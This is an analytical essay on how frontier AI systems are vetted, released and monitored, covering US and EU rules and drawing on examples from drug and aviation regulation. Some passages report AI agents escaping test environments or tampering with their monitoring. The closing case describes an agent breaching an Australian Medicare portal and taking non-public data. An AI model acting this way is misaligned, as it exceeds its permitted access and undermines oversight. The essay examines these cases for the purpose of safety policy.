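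It also had no dates until a meeting on 3 December. The companies then agreed to "hire an external auditor to monitor model safety" by 31 December, according to the White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. They also agreed to form the internal team and publish a timetable for technical controls by then. Minimum standards for the controls are due by 31 January 2027, and the companies "aim" to hold a board committee meeting by the same date.

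Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, notes that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. Faisal (2026), in *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31*, adds that a company faces no penalty for missing the dates. The dated commitments also don't specify what the auditor may see. A company could meet the deadline by signing a contract on 31 December for a narrow AAL-1 review of its safest model. Anyone relying on such an audit in 2027 should ask which versions it covered and whether the auditor saw anything that wasn't public.

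### The independence of the US testing centre

Government reviewers don't need a developer to hire them again, but they can face pressure from politicians. The US centre, part of the Commerce Department, is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). RTTNews' *U.S. Government Steps Up AI Oversight With New Testing Agreements* reports that in May 2026 the centre signed agreements to test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI before release. *What the New AI Executive Order Means for Businesses That Use AI*, by Hayes, Jolson and colleagues, warns that the voluntary federal review of up to 30 days could delay new abilities for companies that depend on frontier models.

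Outsiders can't easily judge how good these reviews are. In August the White House said it wouldn't publish its framework for vetting models (Forlini, *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*, 2026). The centre has also stopped publishing its reports on how safely AI systems perform, according to the Associated Press (*Staff at the US center for AI safety*, ABC News, 2026). The AP report contrasts this with car safety, where the government shares its crash-test data with the public.

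The Associated Press describes a very weak institution. The centre gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget. Its director was fired in April within days of being hired, the replacement resigned after a few months, and the head of its parent institute is now acting director. Two former officials said anonymously that staff had been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that the government could then alter or mute findings to suit the industry, while others think closer ties could bring the centre more influence and money.

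Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), citing the news site The Information, reported in October that the administration planned to move three senior officials from the centre to the White House. They would report to the president's science adviser and the national cyber director, whom the Commerce Secretary had invited six months earlier to help manage the centre.

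Neither report gives an example of anyone changing a test result, but an outsider would have no good way to find out if someone had, because the framework is secret and the reports are unpublished. Publishing the methods and a redacted version of each result would increase confidence more than moving the centre's staff back to the Commerce Department.

### Who pays, who chooses and what the auditor sees

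Brundage and colleagues say an auditor's fee must never depend on the result. That isn't enough, because an auditor can still lose the next contract by being too critical. Developers also control access to their next models, so even an evaluator that takes no money has a reason to stay on good terms with the developer.

The best evidence on how to get accurate audits comes from pollution control. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013), by Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, reports an experiment with industrial plants in the Indian state of Gujarat. Some plants chose and paid their auditors as usual. For others, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and had other inspectors recheck some readings. Auditors under the new system were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant met the pollution limit, and the plants then polluted less.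 The experiment changed several things at once, so it can't show how much the payment method mattered by itself. Measuring smoke is also much easier than judging a safety case, but an AI regulator could still copy all three changes.

Insurers could also pay for audits, since they lose money if they underestimate a risk, or the money could come from an industry levy or a fund run by a regulator. Brundage and colleagues don't recommend any one model yet, but at AAL-3 they require the money to come from someone other than the company. They also want to limit how much of an auditor's income comes from one client. Financial auditors often use a cap of 10% or 15%, which would be hard to meet with so few frontier developers. It would also help to spread the work among more auditors and to set a waiting period before staff move between an auditor and a company it has checked.

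The access an auditor needs depends on what they are testing. To measure what a model can do, they need generous usage limits and a version without safeguards. To find out whether the company would catch a criminal using the model, they need an ordinary account that the monitoring team doesn't recognise. In both cases the company shouldn't be able to watch the tests closely, or it could train the next model to pass them. To protect the company's legitimate secrets, auditors can work on secured computers at its offices, as advisers do before a merger. If a company refuses access without a good reason, the auditor should count that against it in the report.

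Secret test questions also prevent a developer from training for the test, but they don't guarantee a useful score. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (Dave, Truong and colleagues, 2026) simulates AI developers, evaluators, customers, regulators, funders and the media. Over 40 simulated months, developers competed on 13 tests while customers switched between products. The researchers compared each test score with the relevant customers' satisfaction. Keeping the tests private narrowed the gap between the two on most tests but widened it on a few.

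The gap can widen if the private test rewards different abilities from the ones customers need. Suppose a model scores 90 on coding and 50 on safety, and customers care equally about both. On a public test with equal weights it scores 70, which matches what customers get. If a private version gives coding 80% of the weight, the same model scores 82. The simulation uses invented markets and assumes that tests and customers' needs differ, so it can suggest problems but can't measure how common they are. An auditor who keeps the questions secret should still publish what the test covers and how much each part counts.

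## Deciding whether the system may be released

Under most AI laws, the developer still decides whether to release a system once reviewers have finished with its safety case. The law regulates only what the developer must do before release. For a new drug in the United States, by contrast, the FDA makes the decision.

### Four forms of release decision

Release rules take four main forms, listed here from weakest to strongest.

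| Form | Who decides | By when | On what standard | If the reviewer is late |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Publish a report | The developer | The day of release | Its own | No reviewer has to act |
| Notify and wait | The developer, after a reviewer has had time to look | The end of a fixed period | Its own, perhaps changed by what the reviewer finds | The developer may release |
| Release unless stopped | An authority if it objects, otherwise the developer | The end of a fixed period | The legal grounds for an objection | The developer may release |
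| Release only when approved | An authority | A target date, if there is one | Requirements set by law or by the authority | The developer keeps waiting |

American drug law has used both of the stronger forms. From 1938, a company could sell a new drug unless the FDA stopped it, and since 1962 it has needed the FDA's approval. First human trials still go ahead unless the FDA objects within 30 days. The agency aims to decide most standard applications for approval about ten months after accepting them for review, but if it misses that date, the company still can't sell the drug.

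What happens when a review is late can matter as much as whether the reviewer can refuse a release. Suppose developers submit 20 models a year, one of which is too dangerous to release. The reviewer finishes on time for 70% of models and recognises a dangerous one 80% of the time. If every model needs approval, the reviewer has an 80% chance of stopping the dangerous one, but six of the 20 models wait past the deadline. If developers may release a model when its review is late, the chance falls to 0.7 × 0.8, or 56%. If the reviewer can also only advise, and developers heed half of its warnings, the chance is 28%.

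An authority that finishes its review late may still be able to order the developer to withdraw the system. That helps with a chatbot that runs on the developer's own computers, but not with a model whose weights are already public.

### What California, New York and Illinois require

The three American states with frontier AI laws all use the weakest form. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires a developer to publish a transparency report before or when it releases a new or substantially modified frontier model. The report covers the model's intended uses, the languages and kinds of output it supports, and any restrictions on its use.

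A developer with annual revenue above $500 million must also use its report to summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk and describe how far outside evaluators took part. It must publish a safety framework that explains, among other things, how it uses those assessments in deciding whether to release a model. Catastrophic risk here means a risk that one incident kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion of damage.

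The state doesn't have to approve any of this, and the law sets no level of risk at which a release becomes illegal. But the attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation from a large developer that breaks its own framework, so the company's promises become the standard. This gives companies a reason to promise little, because a promise like "we will not release a model that doubles a novice's chance of making a virus" is much easier to break than "we will take appropriate measures". An assessor should read the framework first and mark each sentence that a test result could contradict.

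New York came closest to a real limit on releases. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), the RAISE Act that the legislature first passed would have barred releases posing certain risks. The governor negotiated changes, and the final law drops that ban. *With the RAISE Act, New York Aligns With California on Frontier AI* (Phillips-Robins and Singer, 2026) finds only minor but meaningful differences between the two states' laws. New York's applies from January 2027.

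The Illinois law, which the governor signed on 6 July, requires leading developers to hire independent auditors every year to confirm that they follow their own frameworks, according to NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026). New York's legislature had passed a similar requirement, but it was removed during months of negotiation in which industry was heavily involved. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) says that the rest of the Illinois law closely follows the other two.

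| | California | New York | Illinois |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Due by the day of release | Transparency report, with risk summaries from large developers | Much the same | Much the same |
| In place beforehand | Large developer's safety framework | Much the same | Much the same |
| Outside audit | No | No, removed before the final version | Yes, every year |
| Can the state refuse a release? | No | No | No |

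The Illinois audit happens once a year rather than before each release. A developer could pass an audit in January, release a much more capable model in February and sell it for eleven months before the next audit. The auditor also judges the company against its own framework, so a company with a weak framework can pass easily.

The law firm Akerman compares Illinois's approach with securities law, which makes companies disclose facts about themselves and leaves investors to judge. The comparison is good, but it also shows the approach's weakness. Unlike an investor, who can refuse to buy shares after reading a bad report, a hospital can't opt out of being attacked by someone using a model.

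*Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the Washington think tank AEI, defends mandatory transparency as the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can follow. In a September letter to the Senate, published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), a coalition that includes Consumer Reports and Common Sense Media instead asked for binding government standards and compulsory independent audits. AEI's argument is strongest against rules that name particular tests, which may be out of date in a year. It is weaker against a power to stop a release, which officials can use without predicting the next danger.

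The accountancy firm KPMG (2026) warns that the federal government could challenge or override some of these laws, though it also thinks they could become a national standard in practice. CSIS notes that bills in Michigan and Massachusetts use the same approach.

### The federal government in 2026

At the start of the year, the federal government had no power designed to block a model's release. The Commerce Department's testing centre could examine models under its agreements with developers, including three signed in May, but the developers still decided whether to release them.

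President Trump planned a broader executive order after Anthropic's Mythos alarmed officials in the spring, according to *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats* (Mitchell, 2026). He put off signing it in May, reportedly after calls from David Sacks and other technology leaders. The version he signed on 2 June cut the government's access from 90 days to 30.

That version, Executive Order 14409, is the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. Its scheme for frontier models has four steps:

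1. Federal agencies build a classified benchmark of what models can do in cyberattacks.
2. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), after consulting other officials, decides which models are "covered frontier models".
3. A developer that joins the scheme gives the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners.
4. The developer and the government together choose the partners that get early access.

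The 30 days therefore come before the first release to partners, not before the public launch. For example, a developer might hand over a model on 1 March, release it to partners on 31 March and launch it publicly in May. This is sensible because a model can leak or do damage as soon as anyone outside the company has it.

The order leaves large gaps. Its benchmark covers only cyber abilities, so a model that could help someone make a biological virus but was poor at hacking would not qualify. The order does not set a standard for what counts as safe enough or require the government to report its findings by the thirtieth day. It also says it does not authorise "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". A company that takes part notifies the government and waits, but the order requires nothing of companies that refuse.

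The same month, the government restricted Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Those restrictions are hard to reconcile with a purely voluntary system, but they don't contradict the order's wording. The order's disclaimer about licensing applies only to the section that sets up the voluntary scheme, and another clause preserves whatever authority agencies already have under other laws.

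The agencies had 60 days, until 1 August, to design the framework. On 3 August, SiliconANGLE reported that the White House had invited AI companies to review it (*White House invites AI companies to review its new AI safety framework*, 2026). The administration finalised the framework that month but had not published it by 10 September (CBS News, 2026). The voluntary accord on outside auditors followed later in September. Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, treats it as a decision to stick with self-regulation.

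Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) think all this nearly amounts to an approval regime. In *The strongest AI bills yet*, they say a Senate bill requiring approval before release would in effect formalise what the Trump administration already does. The White House denies that this is an approval regime, in the order and in Sriram Krishnan's July statement that there would be no FDA for AI.

The White House is right about the law, but the government restricted three models in a month without publishing criteria or providing a clear route of appeal, so White House critics are right about what happens in practice. A frontier developer should plan on the assumption that it may release a model unless the government stops it, and that the government can object at any time. It should agree in writing beforehand who in the government will raise objections and what evidence would answer them.

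### The bills in Congress

The Secure AI Act, the narrowest of the main proposals, would give the NSA 21 days' access to a model. Access alone would not let the agency block a release, so the Act by itself would make the 2026 scheme firmer without changing who decides whether a model is released.

The FRONTIER Act began as a discussion draft of nearly 300 pages called the Great American AI Act. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, thought the draft was the best federal framework yet proposed for frontier safety, but that as written it would do more harm than good because it overrode so many state laws. On 23 July Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the draft's core as a separate bill.

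According to the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026), the July version would require every frontier developer to publish a report on a model's abilities, intended uses and risks before or when releasing it, much as California does. Penalties could reach $1 million per violation per day, so a single violation lasting 30 days could bring a penalty of up to $30 million, compared with $1 million in California. The Commerce Department would also license independent verification organisations (IVOs), private bodies that check developers' work. The Foundation for American Innovation says the July bill would let an official suspend a model's development or deployment, and would override new state laws on audits, incident reports and risk disclosure.

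Trahan has since revised the bill, and Obernolte's name is no longer on it. Hashim and colleagues compare the revision with two newer proposals, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act and the SAFE AI Act from Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer.

| | FRONTIER, revised | MONITOR | SAFE AI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Who tests | IVOs | IVOs | Government evaluators working inside the companies |
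| Federal safety standards | None that bind | Approval required | Set by the government, and binding |
| Form of decision | Release unless stopped | Release only when approved | Tests first, then release unless the Commerce Secretary blocks it |
| Use inside the company | Risks reported, in the July version | No separate test mentioned in the comparison | Tests required before it starts |
| Stage | Revised bill | Introduced on 3 December | Discussion draft |

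All three would let the government block a dangerous model, and none would override stronger state laws. That is a big change since September. Senate negotiators were then working on a draft that would have let the government block models and imposed a duty of care on AI companies, but would also have overridden state AI laws (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*).

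Hashim and colleagues call SAFE AI the strongest of the three, even though MONITOR is the only one that requires approval. Their ranking seems right, because approval does little without a demanding standard. SAFE AI would have the government set the standard and run the tests, and it would cover models that are never released to the public. It would also make developers liable when their models take unintended actions that harm outsiders. The bill includes civil penalties and emergency powers against models that pose a serious and immediate danger, according to *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026).

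The bill's weakness is that most of it would not take effect until 18 months after passage, although the emergency powers would start almost at once. If Congress passed it in January 2027, developers would not face the main tests until July 2028.

Companies have also tried to shape the legislation. In October Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, argues that the draft was much weaker than FRONTIER and might make dangerous releases legally harder to prevent than they are now. A weak statute can do that if it substitutes narrow powers for the broad ones officials already use. Readers of these bills should therefore check for clauses that limit existing powers as well as those that create new ones.

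### When the reviewer has too few people

A reviewer with a deadline and no power to block a release needs enough skilled staff to find problems in time. If time runs out before it finds any, the developer releases the model, and the public may assume that the government found it safe. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) writes that the gate in one blueprint for such a system "binds in proportion to CAISI's capacity" (CAISI is the testing centre's earlier name).

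A small agency could quickly run out of people. If an evaluator costs roughly $400,000 a year including equipment, the centre's $10 million budget pays for about 25 people, with nothing left for computing. If a proper review takes 12 people 30 days, the centre can run two reviews at a time, or about 24 a year. That might be enough on average for about five frontier developers. But rivals often launch at about the same time, and if four submit models in the same month, two models get no proper review.

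Under a fixed deadline, the two models are released untested. Under an approval rule, they wait another month, so their developers lose sales and the public may go without a useful product. An understaffed agency's failures can therefore go unnoticed under a deadline, while the delays under an approval rule draw complaints that are likely to bring the agency more money.

Congress could easily reduce the problem by starting the review period only when the developer has supplied a working model, the version without safeguards, and the documents. Otherwise a company can use up a third of the period by delivering a broken setup. The law could also let the reviewer extend the period once, for a stated reason.

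Private reviewers, called IVOs, could also do the vetting. Third Way's *Check Before Launch* presents the government centre and licensed IVOs as two of the strongest ways to make vetting compulsory. IVOs could charge fees and pay salaries that a government office can't match, but they would want to keep their clients. The Institute for Security and Technology suggests that with only about five frontier developers, a government team might be faster and more independent than a new private industry. A government team seems the better choice for the next few years, if Congress funds it.

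### Releasing in stages

A developer can release a system in stages, giving more people access as evidence accumulates. Staged release is the closest AI equivalent of a drug's trial phases. OpenAI did this with its GPT-2 language model in 2019, publishing the smallest version in February and the largest in November.

| Drug development | AI equivalent | What the developer learns |
| --- | --- | --- |
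| Laboratory and animal tests | Tests in a closed environment | What the model can do, and obvious faults |
| Phase 1 | A few trained users | Whether the safeguards and monitoring work at all |
| Phase 2 | Trusted partners with real tasks | Whether it is useful, and what it gets wrong |
| Phase 3 | A small share of ordinary customers | How it behaves with people who haven't been chosen |
| Phase 4 | Everyone, with monitoring | Rare harms |

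The rule of three gives a rough idea of which failure rates each stage can rule out. If a chatbot has 20,000 conversations with trained users and never gives dangerous medical advice, the true rate could still be as high as about 1 in 6,700. If it then has a million conversations with partners, also without a failure, the limit falls to about 1 in 330,000. At that rate, a public service with a billion conversations a day could still give dangerous advice about 3,000 times a day, so the last stage needs monitoring.

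A stage can also include too few cases to show how often the system fails. A hospital might run the sepsis program silently at first, recording its alerts without showing them to anyone, then show them to nurses in one ward. The silent stage is useful because it tests the program on real patients without affecting their treatment. But if the ward sees 40 septic patients in a year and the program misses none of them, the true miss rate could still be 1 in 13. The hospital would learn whether the screens work and whether nurses find the alerts annoying, but very little about how often the program misses a patient.

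Staged release of an AI system differs from a drug trial in several ways. A trial volunteer accepts a risk to their own body, whereas the person harmed by a partner's use of a hacking model may never have heard of the model. Developers also choose partners they trust, so the absence of misuse by those partners is almost no evidence of how criminals would use the model. Each stage must also be reversible. A developer can cut off 500 partners in an afternoon but can't undo the publication of a model's weights, so open release should come last, if at all.

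Before the first stage begins, the developer should write down the conditions for moving to the next. For example, it might require 500,000 partner conversations, no confirmed case of serious harm and a fix for every fault rated "major". Without such a rule, developers tend to follow the marketing schedule. The developer should also check the system before the first stage as well as the last, because even an early trial can do harm, as the thalidomide samples did.

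### Use inside the developer's own company

Internal deployment means that a developer's own staff or systems use a model for real work, often well before the public release. The model may write the company's code, run experiments or help train its successor. Many of the people using it had no part in building it, so internal deployment already falls within the definition of pre-deployment assessment used here.

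In some ways internal use is riskier than sale. An internal agent may have permission to change the developer's training code, which a customer's chatbot can't do. Staff may also use a version with fewer safeguards. If the model misbehaves, it could damage the monitoring meant to detect the misbehavior.

Suppose a developer finishes a model in January, uses it throughout the company from February and submits it in May for a 30-day review before a June launch. A rule that covers only public release would leave the model unchecked for three months, when it may have the most access and the fewest safeguards. Jacobs defended the SAFE AI Act partly by pointing to models that had broken out of test environments and hacked other companies' systems. For the same reason, the September letter to the Senate asked for more examination before both internal and external deployment.

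Existing rules mostly require reports. California's large developers must explain in their frameworks how they manage risks from internal use, and send the state summaries of their assessments of those risks, normally every three months. SAFE AI would go much further by requiring tests first. It would also let the testing centre limit how fast a developer's capabilities grow, and would require "meaningful human oversight". Hashim and colleagues think the oversight requirement could amount to a ban on fully automated AI research.

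Nobody can test a model without running it, so a rule has to allow use in a closed environment and take effect later. A practical starting point is the first time the model receives a password to a real company system, or the first time its work goes into a real product without a person checking it.

Deciding how often to review is harder, because a developer may produce dozens of internal versions a year, and waiting 30 days for each would nearly halt its research. It would make more sense to require a full review when a model's test scores rise by more than a set amount or when it gets new permissions, and a quick check by an internal team the rest of the time. An assessor can start by asking which internal systems the model can reach, who approved each permission, and whether the model could switch off or edit its own monitoring.

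### Weighing benefit against risk

The FDA's reviewers decide whether a drug's benefits outweigh its risks for the patients described on the label, rather than whether it is safe in the abstract. To do this, they consider how serious the disease is, how well existing treatments work, what the new drug adds, what harm it does and whether anything could reduce that harm.

The same hazard can therefore lead to opposite decisions. The FDA kept thalidomide off the market as a sleeping pill, but in 1998 it approved the drug for a painful complication of leprosy, with strict distribution controls that included pregnancy tests and contraception. The drug was just as dangerous, but these patients needed it much more, and the controls removed most of the risk.

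Most AI rules contain only half of this calculation. California's law asks about catastrophic risk, and so do the tests for dangerous abilities. There are decent reasons for this:

- A general-purpose model has no single purpose, so nobody can add up its benefits as a reviewer can for a leprosy drug.
- With a drug, the patient usually gets both the benefit and the side effects. With a frontier model, one person may get cheaper software while another loses their savings to a hacker.
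- Customers can decide for themselves whether a chatbot is useful enough to pay for. They can't protect strangers from it.
- Few people want officials deciding which software is worth having. The FAA doesn't ask whether the world needs another airliner either.

These are good reasons not to demand proof of benefit before every release, but they don't make benefits irrelevant. Allowing any risk implies that something makes it worth taking. If a regulator never says what that something is, it has no principled way to distinguish between a model that helps doctors find tumours and one that writes advertisements when both carry the same small risk of misuse.

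A reviewer who considers only what a model can do can't easily judge one whose danger and benefit come from the same ability. Suppose a model can find 1,000 serious flaws in widely used software. If the developer releases it to everyone at once, attackers can look for all 1,000 while defenders are still fixing them. If defenders get it a month earlier and fix 700, attackers have only 300 left to find. The reviewer would give the same answer in both cases because the model's abilities are the same.

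Executive Order 14409 seems to reflect this, since it says that partners should get early access partly to strengthen the cybersecurity of critical infrastructure. It doesn't say how much benefit would justify how much risk, but an assessor can fill some of the gap by writing down two comparisons. The first is between the harm the model could add and the harm people could already do with models on sale. The second uses the break-even calculation for delays to compare what the public would lose from a delay with what it would lose from a bad release. If a rival already sells an equally dangerous model, both the added harm and the loss from waiting may be small. Every developer after the first could then easily use the comparison of harms as an excuse, so a regulator should check it against the whole industry's releases, not just one company's.

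## Changes, monitoring and recall after release

A test result applies to one version of a system, with the tools and people involved in the test. All of these can change after release. The sepsis alert's maker may retrain it on new records, or a hospital may connect it to a blood analyser that reports results in different units. A company may weaken a chatbot's safeguards without noticing when it fine-tunes the model, which means training it further on the company's own examples. A program can also get worse without any change to it. If a hospital opens a cancer ward, the alert will be used on patients whose treatment suppresses the white blood cells that usually rise in an infection, and it may miss more cases of sepsis.

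Healthcare Brew (2025) cites a review of medical AI that found that even programs with strong clinical data before release "frequently" perform worse in varied real-world settings. *FDA-Regulated AI-Enabled Medical Devices With Pediatric Indications* discusses the extreme case of an algorithm that keeps learning in use and drifts from the version the FDA reviewed.

### Change control plans for medical devices

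A predetermined change control plan lets a maker update a medical device within limits that the FDA approved in advance, without a new review. The FDA assesses the plan together with the device. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) asks for three parts, which the FDA's August 2025 edition keeps:

- a description of each planned change
- a protocol for collecting data, retraining, testing and releasing the update, with pass marks set beforehand
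- an assessment of the benefits and risks

In one hypothetical example from the guidance, a program sounds an alarm when an intensive-care patient becomes unstable. Its plan lets the maker retrain it to reduce false alarms, as long as its sensitivity (the share of unstable patients it catches) stays within a set margin of the original version's. The table gives two other examples from the guidance.

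| Update | Inside the plan? | Reason |
| --- | --- | --- |
| After retraining, the alarm program gives fewer false alarms and its sensitivity stays within the margin | Yes | The maker planned the change and followed the protocol |
| The retrained program can also predict instability before it begins, and the maker wants to say so | No | The plan has no test for predictions |
| A maker retrains ventilator software as planned but checks it against a different reference standard | No | The maker didn't follow the protocol |
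| Software that finds misplaced feeding tubes learns to spot collapsed lungs equally well | No | The plan doesn't include the new function |

The ventilator case is the easiest to misjudge, because the change itself was in the plan. If a maker departs from its plan, the device is generally "adulterated and misbranded", terms also used in the 1906 drug law, and the FDA can have it seized.

A retrained version must be tested on enough cases to show that it meets the pass mark. Suppose the sepsis alert catches 99% of septic patients and its plan allows a loss of half a percentage point, which sets the pass mark at 98.5%. If a retrained version catches 98.9% of 2,000 septic patients, the plausible range is 98.4% to 99.4%, so the maker hasn't shown that it meets the mark. The same score on 4,000 patients gives a range of 98.6% to 99.2%, which is entirely above the mark.

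The FDA's example measures the margin from the original device, so small losses can't add up past that margin over several updates. If each update could instead be slightly worse than the last, ten updates that each lost 0.4 points would take the alert from 99% to 95%, and it would miss five times as many patients. A similar rule limits drift between products. A rival that uses the 510(k) route must compare its device with the version the FDA cleared, not with one the maker has since updated under its plan, unless the FDA has cleared the updated version too.

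Most makers don't yet have such plans. *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* finds them in 28 of the 168 AI devices authorised in 2024, or 17%. The maker of Fibresolve, a program that helps diagnose a scarring disease of the lungs, has used its plan to update the program. According to *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System*, the update had to meet the same targets for overall accuracy as the original, on patients whose data wasn't used in the retraining. The maker also had to check that the update was no worse for particular groups of patients.

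### Substantial modification in the EU, and changed aircraft

Under the EU AI Act, a high-risk system needs a new conformity assessment after a "substantial modification", meaning a change that the provider did not plan for in the original assessment and that either affects the system's compliance or alters its intended purpose. If a system keeps learning after sale, changes that the provider described in advance in its technical documents don't count as substantial modifications.

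A CV-screening supplier could therefore retrain its program every month without a new assessment, provided it followed a documented method and stayed within documented limits. If it replaced the underlying language model without having planned to, it would probably need a new assessment, because the old accuracy and bias results might no longer hold. It would certainly need one if it started selling the program to choose which staff to dismiss. The exemption for planned changes resembles the FDA's, but for most listed uses no authority approves the plan, because providers assess their own systems. An assessor should check that the limits are specific enough that an update could exceed them.

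Aviation law classes a design change as minor if it has no appreciable effect on characteristics such as weight, strength or reliability, and as major otherwise. If a major change is significant, the manufacturer must generally meet the latest safety standards for the affected parts, unless that would be impractical or add little safety. A change so extensive that the FAA would have to re-examine almost the whole aircraft requires a new type certificate.

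This saves much repeated work, but it focuses the review on whatever the applicant lists as changed. The FAA certified the 737 MAX as an amendment to a design it had first approved fifty years earlier.

Companies that modify someone else's aircraft need a supplemental type certificate, which requires them to show that the modified aircraft is safe. A similar approach would work well for companies that fine-tune other developers' AI models. They can't redo all the original developer's tests, but they can test what their own training affected, including the safeguards.

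### When a general-purpose model becomes a new product

A frontier developer may update its model every month, too often for a 30-day review of each version, so the rules have to distinguish a new product from a routine update. California requires a new report for a "substantially modified" model but doesn't define the phrase.

The European Commission's 2025 guidelines treat a model that its developer updates as the same model, so the developer's duties continue through every update. Another company that modifies the model generally becomes its provider if the modification uses more than a third of the computation used to train the original. For a model trained with 3.6 × 10^25 operations, the threshold is 1.2 × 10^25. Removing a model's safeguards takes a tiny fraction of that, so the rule does not cover one of the most dangerous changes.

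A released model should count as a new product if its test scores rise substantially or it gains new permissions, the same changes that call for a full review of an internal version. It should also count as one if it loses safeguards or goes to a very different group of users. A change of tone or a cheaper way of running the same model needs only a short set of repeat tests.

Assessors should compare each update with the last version that had a full review. Suppose a rise of more than 10 points on a hacking test triggers a new review, and the model gains 2 points with each monthly update. Comparing it with the previous month's version would never trigger a review, but comparing it with the last reviewed version would trigger one at the sixth update. Assessors also need the exact version number and a log of changes, because the product's name shows neither.

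### How medicine and aviation find faults in use

Doctors and patients can report a drug's suspected side effects to the FDA, and the manufacturer must pass on serious, unexpected ones within 15 days. Medical device makers generally have 30 days to report deaths, serious injuries and malfunctions that could cause them, or five working days if the danger needs urgent action.

These reports are good at revealing strange events, such as rare liver failure in healthy young people, but poor at revealing an increase in something common. The painkiller Vioxx raised the risk of heart attacks, which many older patients have anyway, and it stayed on sale from 1999 until a controlled trial led its maker to withdraw it in 2004. A 2007 law gave the FDA more power to require follow-up studies after approving a drug. Unfair rejections by a hiring program are even harder to pick out from individual reports,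 because most applicants are rejected anyway and can't see why.

Aviation reporting systems cover near misses as well as accidents. Aircraft manufacturers must tell the FAA about certain dangerous failures within 24 hours of establishing that they happened. Pilots and controllers can also report their own mistakes in confidence to a system that NASA has run since 1976. It helps that NASA has no power to punish anyone. NASA also removes the names, and the FAA generally doesn't penalise someone for an unintentional violation reported within ten days.

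When the FAA finds an unsafe condition in a design, it issues an airworthiness directive, a binding order to inspect or repair every affected aircraft or change how crews operate it. This works because the FAA knows who owns each aircraft. But a directive can still fail if the remedy is inadequate. After the first 737 MAX crash, the FAA issued a directive with instructions for pilots, and it didn't prevent the second crash.

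The AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to keep a monitoring plan and collect performance data throughout each system's life. Organisations that use the systems must watch for problems and report them to the provider. *From Bench to Bedside* notes that the US FDA's 2025 draft guidance on AI devices also discusses plans for detecting data drift, a change in the data a program receives.

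Such monitoring can be slow. If the sepsis alert misses 1 septic patient in 100, a hospital group with 2,000 septic patients a year should expect about 10 misses in six months. If an update doubles the miss rate, it should expect about 20. If the group investigates whenever it counts 16 or more misses in six months, it would detect the doubling about 84% of the time and raise a false alarm in about 5% of six-month periods when the miss rate hasn't changed. But by the end of the six months, the update would have caused about ten extra misses. Checking the inputs is much faster, since a jump in the share of missing blood results would show up within a day.

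### Deadlines for reporting incidents

| Rule | Incident | Deadline after the company becomes aware |
| --- | --- | --- |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| | Death | 10 days |
| | Other serious incidents | 15 days |
| EU Code of Practice, models with systemic risk | Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
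| | Serious cybersecurity breach involving the model | 5 days |
| | Death | 10 days |
| | Other serious harm | 15 days |
| California | Imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours |
| | Other critical safety incidents | 15 days |
| New York, from January 2027 | Critical safety incident | 72 hours |

The EU's deadlines for reporting incidents with high-risk AI systems will have little effect until the rules for those systems start to apply in December 2027. AI medical devices mostly follow the reporting rules in medical device law instead. A company can meet a short deadline before it has found the cause of an incident, because it can send an incomplete report first and add to it later.

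The definition of an incident often matters more than the reporting deadline. California's definition leaves out many serious failures. It covers deaths and injuries from stolen model weights or from loss of control over a model, harm from a catastrophic risk, and a model that deceives its developer in a way that makes catastrophe materially more likely.

### The breach of an Australian Medicare portal

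In June 2026 an internal OpenAI agent without the usual safeguards broke into a government website holding statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events from documents released in parliament. The agent was researching medical spending. After failing to get non-public data from a health institute, it turned to the Medicare portal and retrieved both public and non-public data. OpenAI told the government that the agent had read program files and settings and created a small test file on the server, but that the company had found no evidence of access to patients' records.

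OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach by 12 August, after reviewing billions of past agent runs. On 10 September it emailed the inbox where the agency responsible for Medicare receives cybersecurity tip-offs from the public. Staff there first saw the message the next afternoon. The prime minister's office learned of the breach nine days after the email.

| Delay | Length | What might have shortened it |
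| --- | --- | --- |
| From the breach until OpenAI had recorded it | 54 days | Faster checks of what agents do |
| From OpenAI's record to its email | 29 days | A reporting deadline |
| From the email to the prime minister's office | 9 days | A known contact and a rule for passing reports on |

If a reporting period had begun on 12 August, the news would have come two weeks earlier under a 15-day deadline and 26 days earlier under a 72-hour deadline. Neither deadline would have shortened the first 54 days, the longest delay, because the company hadn't yet noticed the problem. Developers therefore need a duty to monitor as well as a duty to report. For example, they could be required to check within a week whether their agents had entered any outside system without permission.

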